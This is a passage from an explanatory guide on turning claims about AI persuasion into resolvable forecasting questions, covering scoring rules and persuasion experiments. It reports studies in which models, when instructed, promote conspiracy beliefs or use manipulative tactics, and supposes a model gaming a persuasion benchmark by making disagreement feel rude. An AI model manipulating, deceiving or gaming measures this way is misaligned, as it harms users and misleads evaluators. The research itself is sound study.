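# How to write resolvable forecasts about AI persuasion and manipulation

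## What a resolvable forecast is and what persuasion studies measure

A resolvable forecast is a prediction with written rules for deciding afterward whether it came true. People make such forecasts about elections, wars, oil prices and AI capabilities. Many predictions about AI concern persuasion, which means any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. A common one is that AI will become better at persuasion than any human. Whether that prediction can be resolved depends on its wording and on what researchers can measure when someone changes their opinion after talking to a chatbot.

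### The parts of a forecasting question

Forecasters put a prediction in the form of a question. Metaculus' *FAQ*, the guide to an online platform where thousands of people give probabilities for future events, includes this example: would the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021? The question needs a deadline, which here is the end of November 2021. It also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that match possible facts to answers (does a month at exactly 5.0% count as "above"?). The criteria are applied to a resolution source, the document, dataset or body whose content settles the matter, which here would be the government's monthly unemployment figures. Finally, the question needs a resolver, the person, panel or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can do that. The resolver's decision is called the resolution, and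 this question resolved No because the rate dropped below 5% before the deadline.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to be scored according to the text, so it has to cover details such as time zones. For instance, "before June 30" means before midnight UTC at the start of that day.

Sometimes a question can't be resolved as written. Annulment means closing such a question without an answer, so that no forecast on it counts. Metaculus uses two labels for this. A question resolves as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts. For example, one question about the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on a yearly Microsoft report, but that year's report left the figure out. A question resolves as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is poorly defined. For example, a question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition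 never properly defined ignition.

This happens fairly often, even on a platform with human editors. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus' historical rate at about 8% of questions. They also built a system in which AI agents write the questions, and had an expert check 100 of them by hand. Three needed annulling because their sources lacked the necessary data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

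### Scoring a forecast

The usual mark for a yes/no forecast goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the old quarrel over how to grade weather forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, give the version that a large US intelligence tournament used. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

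(f − o)²

Here f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% probability to unemployment staying above 5%. It did not, so the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it had, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

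Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Someone who really believes 80% expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting it. Reporting 100% instead, in order to look decisive, gives an expected score of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes this as the purpose of the rule: a forecaster who inflates or deflates a probability for the sake of appearances pays for it in accuracy. (Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, which has the same property.)

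Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, about 29% resolved Yes. A forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 0.134.

None of this arithmetic works on forecasts written in ordinary prose. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. They also list two defences that forecasters use when a forecast looks wrong: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. A deadline rules out the second defence. Precise resolution criteria rule out the first, because an event that almost meets them resolves as No.

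### The clairvoyant

Under an old test, resolution criteria are precise enough if someone who knew every future fact could answer the question without first asking what the words mean.

The test comes from decision analysis, a discipline that applies probability to practical choices such as whether to launch a product. In the 1970s analysts at SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, interviewed experts in order to turn their knowledge into probabilities, a procedure that Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, set out for other researchers. The interviews ran into problems when the quantity under discussion was loosely defined. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, therefore recommend what they call the clairvoyance test: a clairvoyant should be able to give the value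 as a single number, with no request for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails. The clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether the buying or the selling price. The closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980 at the Chicago exchange passes, in their view. (Even this version leaves out the kind of wheat, which they had just listed as necessary. Presumably the exchange's standard grade fills the gap, but it shows how easily a detail slips through.)

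Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, calls the same idea the clarity test, and Howard later added that the clairvoyant knows everything measurable but has no judgment. The clairvoyant would know every word a chatbot will write and every vote its users will cast, but couldn't say whether the chatbot was "dangerously persuasive", because that requires judgment.

Tetlock describes a tradeoff between rigor and relevance. Forecasting questions that leave no room for argument tend to be about small things, like Spanish bond yields, while the people who read the forecasts want to know whether the eurozone will hold together. The bond yield is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Tetlock recommends asking a cluster of small questions that each bear somewhat on the large one. For AI persuasion, the most common small question is what the result of an experiment will be.

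### How a persuasion experiment works

In a made-up experiment, researchers recruit 2,000 people and ask each to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that a city should ban cars from its centre. A computer then randomly assigns 1,000 of them to spend ten minutes talking with an AI that argues for the ban. The other 1,000 are the control group and do not talk with the AI. Everyone then rates the ban again.

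Suppose the average in the AI group rises from 40 to 52. The control group's average rises from 40 to 43, because people think a little more about a topic once someone has raised it, or answer less carefully the second time. The attitude shift is the AI group's change minus the control group's change, or 12 − 3 = 9. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups were alike on average beforehand, so the conversation is the best explanation for the difference.

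Researchers often report such a result as nine percentage points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 49% is nine percentage points. It is also a rise of 22.5 percent, and a careless summary can confuse the two. On a rating scale, an average shift of nine points could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that a tenth of people moved ninety and the rest not at all, so it doesn't show that 9% of people changed their minds.

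A different 2,000 people would have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval indicates how much the number varies from sample to sample. If individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 6.8 to 11.2. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about 2 to 16.

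Bosse and colleagues' sample is too small to establish that their system's machine-written questions need annulling less often than Metaculus questions. They found three bad questions in a hundred, from which they estimate that 3.9% need annulling, and they say this compares favorably with Metaculus' 8%. But their 95% Bayesian credible interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure.

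The size of a measured shift depends a good deal on what the control group does. Its members may do nothing, or they may have an active control, a comparable activity such as reading an article or chatting with the AI about an unrelated subject. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), the control group flipped through information cards that favored one side. This comparison measures how much more the conversation shifted people than one-sided reading did. The shift would probably be larger against a group that did nothing, so two studies can report different shifts for equally persuasive systems.

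For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a participant signs a petition, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of the AI group and 10% of the control group sign, the odds are 0.25 and 0.111, and the odds ratio is 2.25, even though people in the AI group were only twice as likely to sign. A rise from 40% to 60% also gives an odds ratio of 2.25, but the gap is 20 percentage points instead of 10. An odds ratio is therefore close to useless for a forecasting question unless the baseline is given with it.

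Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting the data, with the outcome, sample and analysis fixed in advance. It keeps researchers from measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. The plan also supplies much of what a forecasting question needs. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), AI models drafted forecasting questions from the plans behind 39 economics papers, without access to the papers. Each question had to have an identifiable intervention, a substantive outcome, a relevant population and a numerical scale, and it also gave the time period and statistical specification if the plan contained them. The models produced 14,103 questions, but the researchers could not match most of them to a unique number in the finished paper. Even a good plan doesn't guarantee that the expected figure will be published, so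 a question that depends on one needs a rule for resolving if it isn't.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

An attitude shift measures how far people moved, but not the method that moved them. Akbulut and colleagues usefully distinguish between methods. Persuasion is their broad category, and manipulation is the part of it that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, is not a form of persuasion.

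Suppose an AI adviser is trying to get a customer to move her savings into a fund. If it tells her the fund's fees and past returns and lets her compare them with those of her existing account, that is rational persuasion. If it detects that she is anxious about retirement and uses that anxiety to get her to sign without comparing anything, that is manipulation, even if everything it says is true. If it falsely tells her that the government guarantees the fund, that is deception. If it locks her out of her account until she agrees, that is coercion, which may not change her mind at all.

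The 0 to 100 scale cannot separate the first three of these. A nine-point rise in a customer's rating looks the same whether she weighed good evidence or gave in to pressure. For this reason Akbulut and colleagues, who study manipulation, call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately. A forecast that resolves on attitude shift alone is therefore about persuasion, even if it is worded as a forecast about manipulation.

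### Capability, use and harm

Predictions about AI persuasion also conflate capability, use and harm, which can vary independently. Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, when researchers instruct it to persuade and participants stay for the whole conversation. Use covers both whether campaigns, companies or scammers deploy such systems outside the laboratory and how often models there use manipulative tactics without being told to. Harm is whether people end up worse off.

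How much a model affects the public depends on its reach as well as its persuasiveness. A model that changes only one mind in a thousand changes 50,000 if it talks to 50 million people, while a far more persuasive one does the public no harm if its developer never releases it. Akbulut and colleagues found that even within a single experiment, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give a high probability to superhuman persuasion in a laboratory and a low one to any visible effect on fraud or elections, or the reverse.

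Capability, use and harm also differ in the evidence available. Capability is the easiest to settle because an experiment has a control group and produces a number. Evidence of use is largely in the records of AI companies, which choose what to publish. Harm is hard to measure because there is no otherwise identical country without chatbots to compare against.

Questions about harm also often lack a practical way to resolve No. Metaculus, for example, asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A clear news report could have established a Yes, but a No would have required someone to show that no such loss had occurred anywhere. Nobody could do that, so Metaculus annulled the question. It annuls such questions even if the event does happen, because forecasters would otherwise learn to lean towards Yes whenever a No couldn't be established.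 "Will AI manipulation cause serious financial losses by 2028?" has the same flaw. It can be resolved only if some organization counts those losses on a regular schedule and publishes the figure even in years with few or none.

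## Why claims of superhuman persuasion are hard to settle

The best-known forecast about AI persuasion came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who posted on October 25, 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added only that this might lead to some very strange outcomes (the post's text is on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page).

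People already disagreed about whether AI had reached superhuman persuasion. About a week later, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) quoted one commentator who thought some AI was "already at that point" and another who saw nothing superhuman about it.

Better evidence hasn't ended the disagreement. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI had beaten debating champions and professional canvassers at changing people's minds. Clark (2026) covered the result under the heading "Superpersuasion" in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, and called it definitive. A year earlier, Clark (2025) had already announced in *Import AI 414* that superpersuasion was here, after an experiment in which an AI steered people towards right or wrong quiz answers better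 than humans did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also accepted the June result but placed AI between the median human and the median professional. Linch counted a much wider set of abilities, including building relationships and founding ideologies, and gave more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening outside the laboratory.

### What Altman left open

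A clairvoyant who knew every future conversation between people and machines would still have to ask Altman at least seven questions before judging whether his claim of superhuman persuasion had come true. Each question has two reasonable answers that would resolve the claim in opposite ways.

Whether an AI's persuasion counts as superhuman depends partly on who the listeners are. Among people who initially opposed a policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Altman's claim resolves Yes if he meant that AI would convert more opponents than people can, but No if he meant that it could convert almost anyone, which is roughly where OpenAI's persuasion risk levels later put the top of the scale.

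Altman also didn't say what the AI would persuade people of. A writer for the prediction market site Manifold points out in the essay *my brush with superhuman persuasion* that getting someone to scroll for a few more seconds is much easier than getting them to reveal confidential information, which is much easier than getting them to betray their family. An AI might beat every human at raising support for a housing policy but do no better than an ordinary con artist at getting a bank clerk to reveal a password.

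The result also depends on how easily people can resist. Researchers pay participants to sit through a conversation, but outside the lab most people can close the window. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory results stop applying at this point, because AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than a good canvasser among people who have agreed to a ten-minute chat, but less persuasive among people who haven't. An AI that does better than the canvasser when alone with a listener could also do worse when a friend is there to answer each of its points.

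Resolution also depends on the channel. Hackenburg and colleagues tested text, so their result can resolve a question about text as Yes, but it can't resolve the same question about voice calls or doorstep conversations. The AI also had the advantage of writing long messages almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone who compares the debaters with the AI as people normally meet it would therefore resolve the question Yes, while someone who insists on equal message lengths and speeds would resolve it No.

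Cost can also reverse a result. Suppose a canvasser wins over ten people in a hundred and an AI wins over six, at a hundredth of the price per conversation. The canvasser does better per conversation, but the AI persuades 60 times as many people per pound spent, which may be all a campaign manager cares about.

"Superhuman" also needs a comparator, meaning the human persuaders or other baseline the AI is measured against. Linch's scale has four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and something meaningfully better than all of those. AI has beaten randomly chosen online workers, but nobody has tested it against the people Linch lists as peak performers, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person.

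The final gap is how long the change has to last. Suppose an AI moves people nine points and a human moves them five, but six months later the AI's listeners have kept one point and the human's have kept three. The AI is more persuasive if the change is measured on the day, but less persuasive if it is measured at six months. Evidence that an AI's effect lasts doesn't settle the comparison by itself. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect persisted two months later, but the experiment had no human persuaders to compare with.

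Filling all seven gaps deals with only half of Altman's sentence. The other half compares two dates, so it needs criteria for superhuman general intelligence and a number of months for "well before". It may be better to drop that half and ask whether AI will pass a given persuasion threshold by a given date. Newer predictions are no easier to resolve. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that "so many people" would get "one-shotted", or won over at once, by super persuasive superintelligences, but he didn't say how many people or when.

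### Altman and Cowen on accidental persuasion

Altman has since described a different worry. In October 2025 he spoke on stage with the economist Tyler Cowen for the *Conversations with Tyler* interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman said that people who think about AI safety mostly worry about criminals using AI to do harm or an AI deliberately seizing power, but he found it scarier that models might take over by accident. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from it, he said, the model might subtly convince people of something without intending to. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and that he worried about this less than many of his friends in AI did. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right, but neither of them said what would change his mind.

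What Altman described isn't persuasion as defined here, because nobody is trying to change beliefs. A question about persuasion would not cover it unless its terms included unintended influence.

The two views are also less opposed than they sound. Cowen was talking about how hard it is for one person to change another's mind on purpose, while Altman was talking about an influence that might be tiny for each person but reach an enormous number of people. He estimated in the same conversation that 10% of the world used ChatGPT each week. A one-point shift could matter in a close election, even though no professor would notice it in a classroom.

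Some evidence suggests that Cowen's experience with students doesn't carry over to machines. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. The pilot studies suggest that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they see its position as fixed. A professor's students do argue back, which may be part of why Cowen finds them hard to persuade. However, the researchers had instructed the AI to change people's minds, and few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the studies don't show that a model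 shifts anyone's politics by accident.

An experiment on ordinary use would separate the two views better. Researchers would find, say, 20 contested issues on which two AI assistants tend to give different answers, then randomly assign people to use one assistant or the other for six months, for whatever they liked. Neither assistant would be told to persuade. Each group should drift towards its assistant's answers if Altman's worry is justified, whereas the groups' opinions shouldn't diverge if people are as hard to move as Cowen thinks. News that changes everyone's opinion would affect both groups alike, so it wouldn't bias the comparison.

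The experiment would have to be large. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With 1,000 in each group, the chance is about one in seven, so a null result would be very weak evidence for Cowen's view. A No should therefore require a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any drift the two sides had agreed would matter. The comparison would also miss any drift shared by both groups, which could happen if both assistants lean the same way because their makers trained them on similar text. Detecting that would require a third group that gave up AI assistants for six months, and people who volunteer for that might be unusual.

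### Whether the idea makes sense at all

Some sceptics doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible, so they doubt that better-worded forecasts would help. They argue, among other things, that there are no extraordinary human persuaders to surpass. Famous politicians usually rise once, in circumstances that suit them, and nobody has shown that they could repeat it elsewhere. Good salespeople succeed largely by finding receptive customers and making many attempts. On this view, persuasion is like tic-tac-toe, which ordinary people already play perfectly, so no machine can do better. People on the other side sometimes cite the AI-box games of the early 2000s, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and reportedly talked several opponents into letting it out. The transcripts have not been published, so nobody can check how he did it.

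Scott Alexander gives a better reply in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a scenario about the near future of AI. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic human were also as charismatic as anything could be, and he compares Bill Clinton's charisma to Usain Bolt's speed. If the limit on running speed were 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would reach it and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, which suggests that his speed reflects the size of the human population rather than a limit on speed. Alexander thinks the same is true of Clinton's charisma.

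Persuasion depends on the listener as well as the persuader, so comparing it to sprinting is a bit too simple. Some people won't change their vote however skilled the persuader is. But there is now evidence against the view that persuasion is like tic-tac-toe, where the best humans already play as well as possible. None of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In short text conversations, at least, it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans anyone has tested, though we don't yet know by how much.

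Another sceptical argument is that persuasion provokes counter-persuasion. The Manifold writer reached this view after the site's users spent a month competing to influence how the writer resolved a market. Each side pushed harder in response to the other, and the writer expects the same of AI-written political messages on social media. A commenter on the essay objected that peer pressure works the other way, as when one person urges a friend to have a drink and others join in. Counter-persuasion also requires an opponent who knows that the persuasion is happening, and a rival campaign can't respond to millions of private chats it never sees. The argument is therefore stronger for public messaging than for private conversation, and a forecasting question should specify which it covers.

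The same writer expects that developers would game any strict benchmark. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Suppose a company trained a model to raise people's ratings at the end of a ten-minute chat. The model might learn to make disagreement feel rude, which would raise its score without changing anyone's opinion. But a forecasting question has to resolve correctly only once. Developers can't train a model on topics that researchers pick after its release, and people are less likely to make a payment out of politeness than to change a rating. The risk of gaming is a good reason not to resolve a question on a benchmark that companies already train against, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

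Writers also disagree about which methods count. Linch explicitly includes deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, takes persuasion to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that AI could become superhuman at persuasion by honest means alone. In Binder's view, the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence, and an AI might be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the AI. Binder compares such an AI to a market maker, a trader who profits by standing ready to buy and sell whenever other people want to.

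Binder's argument is plausible, but it covers only cases in which both sides gain, which aren't the cases that worry most people. A question that allowed any method could resolve Yes because AI had become very good at proposing fair deals. If it allowed bribes, it could also resolve Yes because someone had given the AI a large budget. The Manifold writer similarly argues that a test doesn't mean much if it comes down to how much an AI can spend on bribes.

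Another difficulty is deciding what "superhuman" means. The Manifold writer complains that beating bored undergraduates in a chat window doesn't qualify, any more than beating randomly selected people would make a program superhuman at chess. Beating the best human is a stricter standard. Alexander's examples suggest an even stricter one, which is beating the best human for each listener. People who are immune to Clinton may fall for Steve Jobs, or for a favorite writer whose clear thinking they admire, and a superintelligent AI could in principle combine all of these appeals. The table below uses invented numbers for three equally large groups of listeners who respond to different people. Each figure is the share who change their minds.

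| Persuader | Group A | Group B | Group C | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Politician | 50% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Scientist | 5% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Preacher | 10% | 5% | 45% | 20% |
| Best human for each group | 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| AI | 35% | 30% | 25% | 30% |

This AI is six times as persuasive as the average person. It also beats the politician, who is the best single human overall, but it clearly loses to the best human for each group.

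The idea is coherent, but it covers several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The strictest claim is the hardest to test because researchers can't send a thousand persuaders to the same person one after another. If the first conversation changes the person's mind, the second persuader faces a listener with different views. Researchers could approximate this test by running a pilot study to learn which kind of persuader works on which kind of listener, then matching new listeners accordingly.

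### What a question writer must supply

Anyone who wants to turn a claim like Altman's into a question has to write down an answer to each of these:

- Who are the listeners, do they disagree at the start, and can they leave whenever they like?
- What has to change: a rating, a signature, a payment, a vote?
- How large must the AI's lead be, and must the whole confidence interval lie above that figure or only the estimate?
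- Does anyone argue the other side?
- Do the listeners know that they are talking to an AI?
- Is the channel text, voice or video, and is there any limit on the length or speed of the AI's messages?
- Which methods count, and may the AI deceive, threaten or pay people?
- Has someone instructed the AI to persuade, or does unintended influence count too?
- Is the comparison per conversation or per unit of money?
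- Which humans is the AI up against, how did the researchers choose them, and what preparation and rewards did they get?
- How long after the conversation does the measurement take place?
- What is the deadline, and if the claim is that one thing will come "well before" another, how many months is that?
- How does the question resolve if nobody runs a suitable test in time?

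## Choosing the outcome: what belief-shift studies can and cannot show

A forecasting question about AI persuasion has to specify which change in the listener counts. Researchers have measured how much people agree with a statement, how they intend to vote, what they believe is true, and whether they take a small action such as signing a petition. They have rarely measured more demanding actions. The existing measures are all proxies for influence in ordinary life, and an AI can do well on one and badly on another.

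### Stated attitudes

Belief-shift studies usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. This outcome works for any topic, costs very little to collect and detects small changes. But participants give up nothing by moving a slider, and they may never act on their new rating.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest study of this kind. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants answered the same three questions before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The average shift was 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

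Because ratings are easy to collect, the researchers could compare many methods of persuasion. When they told a model to focus on facts and evidence, the shift was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points. A study that counted petition signatures would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect a difference that small.

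### Vote intention

A person who moves from 100 to 98 on a scale of support for a candidate has shifted by two points but will vote the same way. Asking people whom they would vote for today avoids this problem.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked participants for both a rating and a voting intention. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share for Donald Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, the equivalent rises were about 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre,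 the latter with an AI that was free to use facts.

Vote intention is still only what people say they will do. Lin and colleagues explained the study to participants before election day to avoid affecting real votes, as they told the referees in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Other researchers would probably do the same, so a question that requires an experiment to change votes in a real election may never have a study to resolve it.

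Turnout intentions are also limited as an outcome because the median American in the study already gave a 100% chance of voting, which the AI could not raise.

### Factual beliefs

A study can show whether an AI informed or misled people if it measures their beliefs about facts, which can be true or false, but not if it measures only how they rate a tax policy.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, and the standard version had similar effects in both directions. When the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only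 4.6.

The last of their four experiments used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. A question about AI spreading false beliefs therefore has to specify the model, its instructions, and whether conversations in which the model refuses to follow them count towards the average.

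The average can also hide a difference. In the first experiment, the truth had no advantage on average, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, and only 7% did when it argued in favor. A question about large changes of mind would have captured this advantage.

Changes in what people believed also differed from changes in what they would say in public. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued in favor, the largest rise for any model was 8.8 points, and the data were compatible with no rise. A forecaster who cares about misinformation on social media could easily go wrong by using belief as the outcome.

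### Small and costly actions

An action is harder to fake than a rating. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, the AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points over a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral. (Researchers have also used real donations, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they compared AI with canvassers, and Akbulut and colleagues used paid tasks to study manipulation.)

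The petition experiments give a good reason not to infer behaviour from ratings. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for producing signatures.

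Three things weaken this evidence. The correlation in the first experiment was 0.05, but with only 15 combinations the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is possible. In the second experiment, all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, 16 to 24 points, which left little variation to explain. The comparison is also between versions of the AI, not between people, so a person who changes their mind could still be more likely to sign.

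The attitude shifts came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The AI increased signatures mainly by getting supporters to act, which campaigns value highly, rather than by changing minds. A question that uses signatures to measure changed minds should therefore count only people who opposed the petition beforehand.

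Signing a petition takes a minute or two. The researchers say the actions they measured required relatively little of participants, and they list vaccination and dieting among the behaviours still to be tested. More demanding actions are closest to what people worry about, but fewer people take them, so experiments have to be larger. With 80% statistical power, detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800, even though the relative increase is larger.

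### The choice of control

Suppose four groups rate a proposed congestion charge before and after a ten-minute task. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Effect of the pro-charge AI compared with this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the charge | 50 | 60 | +10 | |
| AI chats about gardening | 50 | 51 | +1 | 9 |
| Fact sheet about the charge | 50 | 56 | +6 | 4 |
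| AI argues against the charge | 50 | 43 | −7 | 17 |

The ratings from people who talked with the pro-charge AI are the same in every comparison, but the effect is 9, 4 or 17 points depending on the comparison group. A question about whether AI can shift opinion by at least eight points would resolve Yes with the gardening control and No with the fact sheet.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The participants were Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the event, 472 in the Trump study and 1,042 in the Kirk study. Some talked with an AI that argued against their theory, some discussed an unrelated topic with an AI, and some read a list of the known facts.

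In the Trump experiment, the AI lowered belief in a cover-up by 7.0 points compared with the unrelated chat but by only 3.2 compared with the fact list, and the confidence interval for the second figure just included zero. A question about whether AI reliably reduces such beliefs would therefore have resolved Yes or No depending on the control. The choice of control mattered less in the Kirk experiment, where the corresponding figures were 7.5 and 5.9.

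In the large UK study, some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. Conversation moved people more than the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. So the message alone moved people about seven points and the conversation about ten. The conversation's effect is about ten points compared with no persuasion, but about three compared with reading the message.

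In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies were smaller, and a three-point difference is easy to miss in a small study.

The election experiments are the easiest to misread because their reported effects are gaps between people who talked with opposing AIs. Lin and colleagues found gaps of about 10 points in Canada and Poland and 2.9 in the US on the scale of candidate preference. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre AI moved participants 5.2 points towards Poilievre and the pro-Carney AI moved participants 4.6 points towards Carney. The Polish figures were similar. A campaign whose chatbot talks to voters who would otherwise have talked to none should expect a shift of about five points rather than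 ten.

A study without a neutral control group cannot resolve a question whose criteria require one. Costello and colleagues reasonably omitted this group from their four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracies, because earlier work had found almost no change in belief among people who talked with an AI about something else.

### Starting attitudes and topics

People who already agree have little room to move. In the UK study, the average shift was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 among those who disagreed at the start. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the averages were 15.9 and 26.5. Recruiting only people who disagree could therefore raise an AI's measured effect by more than half.

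Which side the AI argues also matters. Lin and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Compared with control groups, strong opponents moved about 15 points towards the measure, while strong supporters moved only about 6 points away from it. The 15-point estimate is imprecise because there were only 99 strong opponents, and its confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

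Effects differ even more between topics. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, the gap between arguing for and against a theory was 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 for claims about a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect they found in the US was small because voters had already heard so much about Trump.

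The later election experiments were about different candidates in different countries, so the results don't show that AI became three times as persuasive between late 2024 and mid-2025. A question about progress over time needs a fixed set of topics, or at least a large set drawn in the same way each time. It should also fix the instructions given to the AI. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the opposing AIs fell from about 10 points to about 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland.

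### Dropout and guessing the purpose

Randomly assigned groups can stop being alike if more people leave one of them. Suppose 1,000 people start talking with an AI and 100 quit because it irritates them. The beliefs of the other 900 shift by an average of 10 points. If the 100 had stayed and their beliefs had not shifted, the average for all 1,000 would have been 9 points, and if their beliefs had shifted 10 points the other way, it would have been 8.

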